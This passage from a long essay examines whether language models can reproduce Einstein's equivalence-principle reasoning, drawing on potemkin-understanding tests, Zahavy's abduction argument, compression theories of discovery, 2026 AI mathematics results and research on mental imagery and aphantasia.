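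"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation *f* of a concept as a way of sorting every possible example into valid or invalid, and calls the correct interpretation *f\**. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with *f\** on all of *S* must be *f\** itself. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers all of *S* correctly but its interpretation differs from *f\**. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

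Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example, and just as often when asked to edit one. When they judged whether an example fitted the concept, their reported failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, which is a plain error rate of about 28 per cent.

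In a second experiment, each model wrote either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then said in a separate query which it was. On a scale from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini scored 0.03, and the average over nine models was 0.22. Some models were therefore contradicting themselves rather than making one consistent mistake.

The weakest part of the study is its claim about people. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of errors that they thought no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly. Physics teachers regularly meet students who can recite Newton's third law and then say that a lorry pushes harder on a car than the car pushes on the lorry. In physics, a correct definition is therefore poor evidence of understanding, even in humans. Mancoridis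 and colleagues partly met this objection by also requiring several correct uses of a concept before crediting a model with it, but models that passed this stricter test gave only modestly better answers afterwards.

Their definition is also very strict. A single wrong answer is enough to make *f* differ from *f\**, so a professor who makes one mistake has potemkin understanding. The models tested have all had successors, and none of the 32 concepts came from physics, so the percentages don't show how a model of late 2026 would handle the equivalence principle. The method still carries over well. An examiner could ask a model to invent a situation in which the principle holds, then ask in a new session whether it holds there.

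### Seven levels for one principle

The list below applies these ideas to the equivalence principle. Each level has a sample question and a wrong answer that shows what the model has not understood.

1. State it. *What does the equivalence principle claim?* "That all bodies fall at the same rate" is a telling wrong answer, because it gives the evidence for Einstein's principle in place of the principle, which covers every kind of experiment in a small region.
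2. Derive the bending of light. *Without mentioning curved spacetime, explain why a ray must bend in a gravitational field.* The explanation should go through the accelerating cabin. "Light has energy, energy has mass, and gravity pulls on mass" reaches the right conclusion without using the principle at all.
3. Say where it fails. *Does the principle by itself give the full bending of starlight at the edge of the Sun?* It gives half, and the curvature of space supplies the rest. A model that answers "Yes, 1.7 seconds of arc" knows the number but not what it depends on.
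4. Apply it in a new setting. *An astronaut in orbit shakes a bottle of oil and vinegar. Will the oil rise to the top?* It won't, because the bottle and both liquids are falling together, and nothing presses the denser liquid to the bottom. The telling wrong answer is "No, because there is no gravity up there". At a height of 400 kilometres, gravity still has (6,370 ÷ 6,770)² ≈ 89 per cent of its strength on the ground.
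5. Drop it when the premises change. *If wood fell faster than iron, would a wooden ball float in a falling iron cabin?* "Yes, everything floats in free fall" is the answer of a model that has kept the conclusion and lost the reason.
6. Stay consistent across wordings. *Can someone in a sealed rocket tell its thrust from gravity?* A model may correctly say no, and then, when the rocket has become a lift and the question is in French, recommend a set of bathroom scales. The scales would show the same weight in both cases.
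7. Notice, unprompted, that the equality of the two masses needs explaining. *Here are thirty measured properties of the substances in an invented world. What would you investigate first?* Two of the columns have unrelated definitions and agree to eight decimal places. The telling mistake is to delete one of them as a duplicate.

The wrong answer to the fourth question begins with the right word, so an examiner should ask for reasons as well as results. The sixth should be scored carefully, because requiring a perfect record across many wordings would mostly penalize ordinary unreliability, as in ABench-Physics. The pattern of errors is more useful, since errors scattered across all the wordings suggest carelessness, while errors that all concern rockets suggest a gap in understanding.

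The seventh level is a different kind of task from looking for anomalies. When GPT-6 Astra saw a ball start to move by itself in LongChang's virtual room, the motion went against its expectations, but nothing about the equality of inertial and gravitational mass looks wrong. Students cancel the *m* on both sides of *ma = mg* and get the right answer, and for two centuries physicists could use Newton's theory without knowing why the two masses are equal.

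### What a physics graduate could do

Nobody seems to have given such a list to physics graduates, so this is an estimate of how they would do. Nearly all of them could state the principle in some form, and most could derive the bending of light if they had taken a course in relativity. Most would answer the oil and vinegar question correctly with a little thought, though some would say that there is no gravity in orbit. They should have little trouble with the altered world, because it needs only Newton's second law, and their answers would mostly stay consistent from one wording to the next. Many would fail the third level, because the factor of two at the Sun belongs to general relativity, which many physics degrees leave optional. Very few would pass the seventh level without a hint.

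The first six levels cover what people ordinarily mean by understanding the equivalence principle, and a person can reach all six from a good textbook. Almost everyone who understands the principle, including physics graduates, learned it from someone else. Planck had the relevant facts in June 1907 and leaned towards the opposite view, but nobody would infer that he couldn't follow Einstein's argument once he read it. Likewise, a machine that fails an Einstein test may still understand the principle when somebody explains it.

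Discovery can also come without full understanding. Lorentz had the equations of special relativity but kept the ether, and Hla's model produced the words "locally equivalent" but then explained light without relying on that equivalence. Krenn and colleagues argue that rediscovering a known law does not show that a machine can contribute new scientific understanding. Its builders know what they hope to find and may unknowingly put part of the answer into it, for instance by choosing how to represent the data.

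## Is there a step in Einstein's reasoning that a language model cannot take?

Zahavy thinks a modern language model could do much of the work Einstein did between 1907 and 1915, but could not have had the thought that started it. In *LLMs can't jump*, he calls such models "structurally incapable" of that step. If he is right, a larger model trained on more text would still fail a test aimed at the equivalence principle.

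### The jump

Zahavy starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, which *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) dates to 1952. An arc rises from experience, at the bottom, to the axioms of a theory. Logical steps lead from the axioms to particular predictions, which scientists compare with experience. Einstein held that no logical path leads from experience to the axioms, so scientists reach them by an intuitive jump. For gravity, the experience is that all bodies fall alike, the axiom is the equivalence principle, and the predictions concern light and clocks.

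To say what kind of reasoning the jump is, Zahavy uses the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of inference into three kinds. Peirce illustrated it with a bag of beans:

| Inference | Given | Concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag. | These beans are white. |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag, and they are white. | All the beans in this bag are white. |
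| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white. | These beans are from this bag. |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Zahavy then argues by elimination:

1. Induction could not have produced the equivalence principle, because there was no error to learn from. Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly, and astronomers blamed its one known failure, Mercury's orbit, on an unseen planet.
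2. Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction starts from axioms and cannot supply them.
3. Einstein therefore reached it by abduction, which he carried out by simulating a bodily experience. He imagined being in a closed cabin, found that acceleration would feel exactly like gravity, and concluded that they were the same thing.
4. A model trained on text has no such experience to simulate, so it cannot make the jump.

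Zahavy concedes that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity and calculate Mercury's orbit from it. It might also have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein and Grossmann by two years, by testing which of their assumptions to drop. He thinks a model could find contradictions between accepted theories, much as software finds bugs, but could not invent the axiom that removes them. He limits his claim to the physical sciences.

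His remedy is a simulator that a model can act in. Google DeepMind's Genie, for example, generates a scene that responds to a user's actions. With a better version of Genie, a model could cut the elevator's cable and see what happens. *Position*, the version of the paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, keeps the preprint's abstract word for word, including the phrase "structurally incapable".

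The word "abduction" covers two different abilities here. In the example of the beans, the reasoner already knows the rule and infers a case of it. Language models do this whenever they suggest which illness would explain a set of symptoms. Einstein needed a new rule, and Zahavy includes this ability by adding "or a new Rule" to the definition. The claim that models fail is plausible only for new rules. Even there, Zahavy makes an exception for the ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. He accepts that these puzzles require an abductive leap but finds that they lack physical sensation, so his case depends heavily on the third step.

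### A contradiction is also an error

The first step is true of predictions. A program that adjusted Newton's theory only where it disagreed with measurements would have found almost nothing to adjust in 1907. (Zahavy says experimenters had confirmed the equality of the two masses to one part in a billion. The figure available to Einstein was one in 20 million, which makes no difference to the argument.)

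But physicists had another kind of error to work on, because Newton's instantaneous gravity contradicts special relativity. Anyone could find this contradiction by reading, and Zahavy concedes that a model could too. His remark that without bad predictions there is "no gradient" describes how a network's parameters change during training. A trained model that reasons in steps can work on a contradiction without changing its parameters.

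The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was also in print, so a library in 1907 held both of the clues that Einstein combined, but having them was not enough. Poincaré and Minkowski repaired the contradiction without using the equality, and Planck was inclined to give the equality up. Einstein treated it as exact and as the key to the repair. That was a judgement about which fact to build on, and having a body cannot alone explain it, because the other three had bodies too.

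### Discovery as compression

Zahavy's main target is a theory that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber set out in 2008. On this theory, scientific discovery is a search for shorter descriptions of what people observe, and the pleasure of discovery comes from progress in shortening them. A table of a thousand falls, with a height and a time for each, shrinks to the formula d = ½gt², a list of heights and some small corrections. One standard way of keeping score adds two lengths:

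total length = length of the theory + length of the data when the theory is known.

Mercury shows how this score would have worked in 1907. Newton's theory left 43 seconds of arc per century unexplained in the precession of Mercury's orbit. The shortest repair is to write "43" into the tables by hand, which takes two digits, or about 7 bits. Adding a hidden planet takes more bits, because it needs six numbers for its orbit and one for its mass. General relativity needs no extra number, but stating the mathematics of curved spacetime takes far more than 7 bits. Zahavy is right to the extent that a program that compressed only the astronomical data of 1907 would have written down "43" and stopped.

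Schmidhuber's defenders can reply that the score also counts the length of the theory. In Newton's physics, bodies resist acceleration and gravity pulls on them, and it is a separate fact that inertial and gravitational mass are equal. A theory in which inertia and gravity are one thing doesn't need that separate fact, so it is a compression even if no measurement changes. Zahavy answers that such simplicity is visible only after the theory has been found. Before finding it, Einstein worked through equations he later abandoned and a 1913 theory that was more complicated than Newton's. A machine built to compress might never have accepted those intermediate steps.

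That answer is a valid objection only to a machine that rejects any change that doesn't shorten the description at once. A machine whose goal is compression could accept a longer description temporarily if it led to a shorter one later, just as a chess program can sacrifice its queen to win the game.

A harder problem for the defence is that many unexplained facts would shorten the description of physics by a similar amount if a theory explained them. For instance, the proton and the electron carry electric charges of equal size to extraordinary precision, and experiments have not confirmed any of the theories proposed to explain why. In 1907 the equality of inertial and gravitational mass was one short line that a better theory might remove, and nobody could have told from the compression score that this line was worth eight years of work. Compression describes well what is good about general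 relativity, but it would have been a poor guide to where to look for it.

### Did the idea need a body?

There is little historical evidence for the third step. Of Einstein's two recollections, only the Kyoto lecture mentions that the falling man does not feel his weight, and the 1907 article does not discuss what anybody feels.

Feeling would also have been a bad guide. A diver who has adjusted her weights so that she neither rises nor sinks feels almost weightless, but gravity is as strong as ever, and a piece of lead sinks when she lets go of it. A similar feeling therefore doesn't show that two situations are physically the same. The falling man's situation is different because everything he releases stays with him, whatever it is made of. This follows from the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, which anyone can read about but nobody can feel to one part in 20 million.

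People have also written a great deal about what falling is like. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, uses this to pose a dilemma for those who think discovery requires a body. If they mean only that physical concepts first came from creatures with bodies, then language models already inherit the benefit from human writing. If they mean that the reasoner must be in contact with the physical world while it reasons, then a single discovery made without such contact proves them wrong.

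Farmer offers one from July 2026. He showed Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic that accepts images as well as text, a figure about gravitational-wave memory, the lasting displacement that a passing gravitational wave leaves behind. He asked it to search the web for images that looked similar and to examine where they came from. The model remarked that part of the figure followed the drawing convention of maps of weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by matter in front of them. It proposed that the two fields were using the same mathematics. In both, the calculation multiplies a pattern of angular scale ℓ by

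(ℓ − 1) ℓ (ℓ + 1) (ℓ + 2),

apart from a constant. This is zero for ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1, so both calculations lose the same two coarsest patterns.

Einstein also recognised that two apparently different things, inertia and gravity, were one. But Farmer had told the model to look for resemblances, which is a large hint, comparable to telling a physicist in 1907 to look for something that behaves like gravity. Farmer acknowledges that nobody has checked the result independently.

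Human discoveries provide better counterexamples. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, use Planck's proposal of 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in portions,

E = hν,

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and *h* is a constant. Planck got there by counting the ways of distributing energy among oscillators, which involves no bodily experience. Balani and Panda say that he was driven by the prediction of classical physics that a hot body should radiate infinite energy. This is the textbook story, but that prediction played little part in his work. He was looking for a derivation of a formula that he had fitted to new measurements. Planck therefore had the kind of error signal that Einstein lacked, and his case counts against the need for a body without showing how someone makes a jump when the data are silent.

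Balani and Panda also report a reply to Zahavy by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's field equations without needing to imagine anyone falling. Feynman began with special relativity and quantum theory and treated gravity as the effect of massless particles called gravitons. However, he knew which equations he should arrive at, and his starting point did not exist in 1907. His derivation shows that general relativity doesn't logically depend on the falling man, but it doesn't show that somebody could have discovered the theory without imagining him.

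The proposed remedy, Genie, does not supply the sensation that language models are said to lack. It produces moving pictures, and a picture of a man floating in a cabin contains no feeling of weightlessness. *Einstein World Models* (2026) makes a similar proposal to let language models visualise a scene while they reason, which also gives them images rather than sensations. If images are enough, sensation was not what the models were missing.

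A simulator also cannot settle how light behaves, any more than a person imagining the scene can, and this limit matters more for the equivalence principle. In a simulated cabin on a planet, the ray from a lamp bends only if the simulator's designers or training data already included gravity's effect on light. A simulator built on the physics of 1907 would show a straight ray, which would count against Einstein's conjecture.

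### What would make the limit structural?

Zahavy supports his fourth step with failures of existing models. They had trouble inferring the rules of arithmetic and doing spatial tasks that toddlers find easy, and the orbit network of Vafa and colleagues did not learn Newton's law. These failures are reasons to doubt particular models. A structural limit would have to come from something in the design that no amount of training could change, and the only such feature Zahavy names is the lack of sensory grounding.

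Balani and Panda suggest a different structural cause. A language model uses the same energy to produce a false sentence as a true one, so they argue that nothing forces it to abandon a rule that keeps failing. They cite measurements of how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next words, which is a sign of its uncertainty. In one of Meta's Llama models, the spread barely changed between easy and hard physics tasks, while accuracy fell from 100 to 17 per cent. A model whose uncertainty doesn't rise when it is wrong will have difficulty choosing between hypotheses. But the result doesn't show that a model cannot produce a new hypothesis, and developers can penalise errors without new hardware by using reinforcement learning to reward right answers during training. Balani and Panda have not tested whether a machine that used more energy when it made errors would do any better.

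One part of the jump, giving up the answer that comes naturally, is easier to test in a model. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) built puzzles for this from category theory, a branch of mathematics. The smallest works roughly like this. A hidden set lies between a one-element input and a one-element output. An operation on the hidden set leaves the element that came from the input in place, and doing it twice puts everything back where it was. How many elements does the hidden set have?

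The simplest answer is one element. Shi and colleagues then add that the operation must move something and that the set has at most three elements. One element is now too few, because it has to stay in place. With two, the first still stays in place and the second has nothing to swap with. The set must therefore have three elements, one that stays in place and two that swap.

GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the simplest answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra conditions, and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. The full set of fourteen models gave the excluded answer only once in 13,300 answers, but an answer that avoided it could still be wrong. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which answer without writing out their reasoning, broke a rule in 2,385 of 2,416 answers. The much smaller gpt-oss 20B, which writes out its reasoning, solved 97 per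 cent of the original puzzles. All three are text-trained networks of the same general kind, so a failure that looks structural in one can be absent in another.

These puzzles don't test Zahavy's central claim. Once the conditions are stated, the answer follows by deduction, which he already accepts that machines can do. In 1907 nobody gave Einstein the condition that would rule out Newton's picture. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a full test would require the model to propose the conditions and the form of the answer.

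*The Socratic PAUSE* describes Zahavy's limit as still debated outside puzzles, because Google's Co-Scientist has generated hypotheses and laboratories have confirmed some of their predictions. Those successes show that "cannot form new hypotheses" is too strong a claim, but not that a machine can replace a basic principle of physics.

### Choosing what to work on

In July 2026, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues offered a rival diagnosis in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* They agree with Zahavy that Einstein's step was neither induction nor deduction, and they too would like AI systems to have physical intuition. But they argue that the difficulty for machines is judging which new ideas are worth the effort, not creativity, because a system that can search through enormous numbers of possibilities can easily produce new ideas.

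They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new frameworks. AI systems have contributed solutions, such as predictions of how proteins fold, and some laws, such as a formula for the concentration of dark matter. For new frameworks, such as general relativity, their table has a question mark instead of an AI example. They also think the field is moving away from such discoveries. Astronomers went from predicting eclipses by their cycles to Kepler's laws and then to Newton's principles. AI, in contrast, began with programs that looked for equations, and its most visible successes now come from networks that predict well but don't explain much.

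Shalyt and colleagues give two reasons why models lack this judgement. Good physicists choose problems by a gut feeling that they rarely write down, so models have little text to learn it from. Developers also train models to give answers that people find plausible, which draws the models towards the consensus. A revolutionary idea looks wrong to most of the field at first, and Einstein held on to his for years.

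This fits the events of 1907 better than Zahavy's account does, since the facts were available to everyone and Einstein's contribution was choosing what to build on. It also leads to different remedies. Shalyt and colleagues would train models to propose questions and to hold on to an unpopular hypothesis long enough to test it. They would also give models software that tries out temporary axioms, derives their consequences, and discards any axiom whose consequences conflict with the data. A model trained only on text could use both the training and the software.

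Their account has weak points too. Scientists do record some of their judgement about what is worth pursuing, in letters, referees' reports and grant applications. A great physicist's gut feeling is also less reliable than the famous cases suggest. Einstein spent most of his last thirty years trying, without success, to unify gravity and electromagnetism. Anyone who studies only his successes will overestimate how well he could recognise a good question in advance.

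Models can also struggle when someone else chooses the question. GPT-6 Astra still missed most of the altered laws in Yang and colleagues' virtual room after the researchers told it to look for them and gave it a clue.

### Posed and unposed problems

The best evidence that machines can have new ideas comes from the mathematics of 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number grows only barely faster than *n*. To disprove this, the model combined techniques from two fields of mathematics, as Shalyt and colleagues recount.

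In July, Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture held that if a polynomial rule for moving every point of a space changes all small volumes by the same nonzero factor, then another polynomial rule can undo it. The counterexample was hard to understand at first, but people later explained it geometrically and generalised it.

In October, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is the first half of a prize problem, and the second half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026) were the outside experts who accepted the proof, but they wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the proof did not properly credit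 the human work it rests on.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude, and Lean, a program that checks every step, verified it. Alpöge had guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

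Zahavy could classify the two proofs as deduction, and he exempts mathematics from his claim about physical simulation anyway. But finding a proof takes more than deduction, because the axioms don't indicate which intermediate result to aim for. Someone has to guess that a certain statement, if true, would make the theorem follow. That guess has the form of Peirce's abduction, and deduction only checks it afterwards. The two refutations also count against the idea that training for plausible answers keeps a model inside the consensus, since a model can leave it when it has a way to check that it is right.

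All four problems came with a precise question, which mathematicians or physicists had considered important for generations, and a clear standard for a correct answer. The Yang–Mills proof, the closest of the four to physics, concerns a theory that physicists wrote down in 1954. Work in physics shows the same pattern. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports that researchers used GPT-5.2 Pro to help show that certain interactions between gravitons, which physicists had long assumed to be zero, can occur under particular conditions. But the question came from an earlier result about gluons, the carriers of the strong force.

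One could state Einstein's problem of 1907 as "Find a principle that makes inertial and gravitational mass equal by necessity and lets special relativity be applied to gravity." A machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might well solve it, even without having read Einstein. But whoever stated the problem that way would already have done much of what Einstein did. A machine that had to formulate the problem itself could produce thousands of similar ones, and it would have no equivalent of Lean for checking which one was worth pursuing for eight years, as Einstein did.

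## Does this kind of reasoning need mental images?

In the 1940s the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked Einstein what kind of mental images he used, and printed the reply as an appendix to his book about mathematical invention. Einstein wrote that words "do not seem to play any role in my mechanism of thought". He worked with signs and more or less clear images, "of visual and some of muscular type", which he could call up and combine at will. He searched for words only once he could repeat this "combinatory play" whenever he liked, and he found the search laborious.

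If that is accurate, and if such play is necessary, a machine that works in text lacks the medium in which Einstein did his best thinking. But the letter is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Einstein wrote it more than 35 years after 1907 and did not mention gravity or the falling man in it. He told Hadamard that he was not satisfied with his answers. He thought that full consciousness "can never be fully accomplished", so by his own account he saw only part of what went on in his mind. He used the play of images to look for logical connections, so it was not a substitute for logic. In a 1933 lecture at Oxford, excerpted in Akban's *Weekend quote*, he advised anyone curious about physicists' methods: "don't listen to their words, fix your attention on their deeds."

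The muscular elements have some independent support. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) describes earlier studies in which moving a hand helped people rotate an object in their minds if the two turned in the same direction, and hindered them if the directions were opposite. This fits Zahavy's idea that Einstein simulated a bodily experience, but it doesn't show that such a simulation is necessary.

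### Turning objects in the mind

Psychologists wanted evidence that did not depend on people's descriptions of their own thinking. *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971) reports the best-known experiment, in which eight adults each looked at 1,600 pairs of drawings. Every drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half of the pairs showed the same object from different angles, and in the other half one object was a mirror image of the other. The participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

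The eight participants answered correctly 96.8 per cent of the time. For matching pairs, their response time rose linearly with the angle between the two objects, from about 1 second at 0 degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. The average rate was roughly 60 degrees per second, as if people turned one object in their minds at a steady speed until it lined up with the other. All eight said they did this. Turning an object in depth changes its drawing in complicated ways, yet it took no longer than turning the drawing on the page. So whatever the participants were turning represented a solid object and not just a flat drawing.

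The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn found a similar pattern for distance. People memorised a map, imagined it, and concentrated on one landmark. The further away a second landmark was, the longer they took to "see" it. Kosslyn concluded that mental images are depictive, meaning that each part of the image stands for a part of the object, and distances within the image correspond to distances between those parts.

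### Pictures or descriptions?

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Mental imagery* (2002) that most such results reflect what people know about the world, not how images are built. He asked readers to imagine a yellow filter on top of a blue one. The overlap should look green, but people who don't know how filters combine generally get it wrong, so the colour in the image comes from the person's knowledge. He thought that people asked to imagine looking across a map likewise know that looking across a real one takes time, and so they act out the delay.

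He and a colleague tested the idea with a map on which one light goes out as another comes on. People imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the new light. This time the distance between the lights didn't affect how long they took. If the image were an inner surface that attention had to cross, new instructions should not have removed the effect. Kosslyn's side could answer that people don't always scan a real map either, since a light that comes on attracts the eye at once.

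Pylyshyn conceded that mental rotation is harder to explain by knowledge alone. He suggested that the mind recalculates a description of the object in many small steps, because its working memory can't manage a large turn at once. This is supported by the finding that people comparing two drawings look back and forth between them to check particular features. The apparent speed of rotation also depends on how complex the figure is, which would not happen if the mind turned a picture as a rigid whole.

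Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that such knowledge is not a complete explanation, and that only facts about the brain could settle the debate. Parts of the visual cortex form a map of the visual field, and many studies have found activity there when people imagine things. Kosslyn had also found that imagining a larger object shifts this activity, as seeing a larger object does. Pylyshyn objected that a larger picture would cover a larger area, whereas the activity only moved. He defended the view that thinking in images uses the same kind of representation as any other thinking, but only as a starting point that nobody had refuted. He admitted that he did not believe it in his "heart of hearts".

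The two sides would look for different things in a machine. Kosslyn accepted that an array in a computer can be depictive even if its cells are scattered across the hardware, as long as the program treats them as neighbours. In this sense, a program would have an image if it stored Einstein's cabin as a grid and followed the ray from cell to cell to find where the light lands, but not if it just stored the sentence "the ray lands below the height of the lamp". Pylyshyn answered that nothing about an array forces a program to pass through the cells in between. The programmer adds that rule, and could add it just as easily to a list of sentences. He would want to test whether the machine's picture-like behaviour came from its construction or from its knowledge, for instance by checking whether the behaviour persisted when the instructions changed.

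### People who picture nothing

Between 1 and 4 per cent of people report having no mental images, a condition called aphantasia (McCarty and Morales, *Artificial Phantasia*, 2025). They include scientists such as the geneticist Craig Venter, who led one of the first two projects to sequence the human genome. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton thought that "scientific men as a class have feeble powers of visual representation" (quoted in *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye*, 2025), but he relied on a small questionnaire, which is weak evidence about scientists in general.

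An experiment described in *Imagine, and you will find* suggests that people with aphantasia differ from others in their inner life, not only in how they describe it. When each eye sees a different picture, people become aware of one picture at a time. Imagining one of the pictures beforehand makes most people more likely to see that one, but it did not have this effect in people with aphantasia.

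People with aphantasia do well on tasks that seem to require mental images. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* reports that they were at least as accurate as other people at mental rotation, though often slower. Their descriptions of imagined or future scenes were less detailed than other people's.

A man known as MX suddenly lost the ability to picture even his wife's face. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* compares his mental rotation with that of ten men of similar age and occupation. He was just as accurate, but his response times followed a different pattern, rising between 0 and 40 degrees of rotation and then staying nearly flat up to 160 degrees. He said he compared the angles between the objects. A test that recorded only answers would have shown no change in his thinking.

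People with aphantasia may still have mental images without being aware of them. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (2025) describes a study in which they answered questions such as whether a beaver or a fox is longer. They were as accurate as other people but slower, except on questions about spatial layout. The paper suggests that they had unconscious images, but they could also have used methods that aren't visual. Neither explanation requires them to experience a picture.

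People blind from birth provide a further check. Pylyshyn cites more than a dozen studies in which blind people showed nearly all the effects that psychologists attribute to imagery, including the patterns in reaction times. Blind children also learn words for spatial relations as readily as sighted children do. But blind people can lack knowledge of how things look. People blind from birth pointed accurately to the two sides of an imagined object when it was close, but they did not narrow the angle between the two directions when they imagined it further away.

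The elevator argument doesn't use that kind of knowledge. Following the flash across the rising cabin involves positions and times, but not colours or how large a cabin looks from across a field. Nobody seems to have tested people with aphantasia or people blind from birth on this argument. But if they can rotate objects and keep track of where things are, they have what it requires, so conscious visual images aren't necessary for following it. Such images might still help someone invent it. The argument might also depend on some inner representation of space, conscious or not.

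### An umbrella made of letters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Mental Imagery* says that writers often confuse the experience of an image with the picture-like representation that is supposed to cause it. With machines, both also need to be distinguished from success at imagery tasks. A model could solve such a task without any picture-like representation, and even if it had one, it might not experience an image.

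McCarty and Morales tested whether models could solve the tasks by adapting a 1989 experiment that psychologists had taken as good evidence for mental pictures. In a typical item, the task is to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom. The answer is an umbrella. They used 12 of the original items and wrote 48 new ones. A hundred people each listened to 15 of the items and answered without drawing. Another 376 people and the two researchers then rated how well each answer fitted the finished shape, from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Completely").

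| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, drawing a picture at each step | 2.77 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 clearly beat the human average, but o3's lead was too small to pass the threshold McCarty and Morales had set to allow for their many comparisons. People said they didn't know in 54 of their 1,500 answers and the models never did, but this can't explain much of the gap. Even if all 54 answers got the lowest score, replacing them with average guesses would have raised the human result by less than 0.1.

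The umbrella can be worked out from coordinates, without a picture. The straight side of the D can run from (0, 0) to (0, 2), with the curve reaching out to (1, 1). A quarter-turn to the left moves every point (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*). The straight side then runs from (0, 0) to (−2, 0), and the furthest point of the curve is at (−1, 1), above the middle of that side, so the D is now a dome on a flat base. A hooked stick hanging from the middle of the base makes it an umbrella. A model that writes out its reasoning can work this way, and GPT-5 did much better when it was free to reason at length. This makes the comparison with people a little unfair, because a model's written reasoning serves as scratch paper and the human participants had none.

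A model might also guess the answer from the parts, because few familiar objects look like a D and a J. McCarty and Morales reply that the new items need up to four steps, including rotations and reflections, and that even on the published items, no model got every one right. A stronger check would keep the same letters but change the last step, so that they form a different object from the one they suggest.

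Participants' scores also did not correlate significantly with how vivid they rated their own mental imagery in a questionnaire. The only participant with complete aphantasia came fifth out of 100, while the seven with the most vivid imagery ranked between 18th and 94th. One person is weak evidence, but the task seems to be a poor test of whether somebody has mental images.

Models have done badly on other tasks of this kind. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) asked them what a piece of text would look like upside down, as "wow" becomes "mom". Most models read the text easily but scored close to zero at predicting the rotated version, even when they received the original as plain text. People can find rotation hard too. They got only about 46 per cent of the mental rotation questions in *Spatial-IQ* (2026) right, so matching the human score on such a test is not always impressive.

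### Whether drawing helps

The table shows that o3's score dropped when it had to draw every step. Drawing should have helped if picture-like thinking were what the model lacked. But image generators often make mistakes when they combine shapes, so the drawings may have misled it.

In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) connected a model to a program that correctly draws and rotates three-dimensional objects, but accuracy on rotation tasks still never exceeded 62.5 per cent. They conclude that current models are bad at perceiving depth and motion in images and at deciding where in an image to look next. This is discouraging for Zahavy's proposal to give models a simulator, because a model that can't interpret the simulated scene would learn little from it.

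Models often do better with words than with pictures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gave them three standard psychological tests in both written and pictorial form, and they did better on the written version of each. In one case, GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the image came with text that added no new information. In a small trial, people found the written version of one test harder than the pictorial one.

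Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, suggests that words may suit reasoning because a sentence can record only the facts that matter, which leaves fewer possibilities to consider. Half a minute of very poor video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, almost as much as the whole of *War and Peace*, which takes up about 3. Rothschild argues that this economy is why only systems trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects. A writer can describe Einstein's accelerating cabin in under 100 bytes by leaving out details such as the colour of the walls, but must first decide which facts matter.

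### What vision leaves behind in a model

Most leading models now learn from images as well as text, so their success doesn't show what language alone can do. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models use what they learned from images when they solve problems in words.

At each stage of its work, a network holds a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues averaged these lists for text and for images, and took the direction *v* from one average to the other, scaled to a length of 1. While the model worked on a written problem, they removed the part of its activity *h* that lay along this direction:

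new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*.

If *h* were (3, 4) and *v* were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4).

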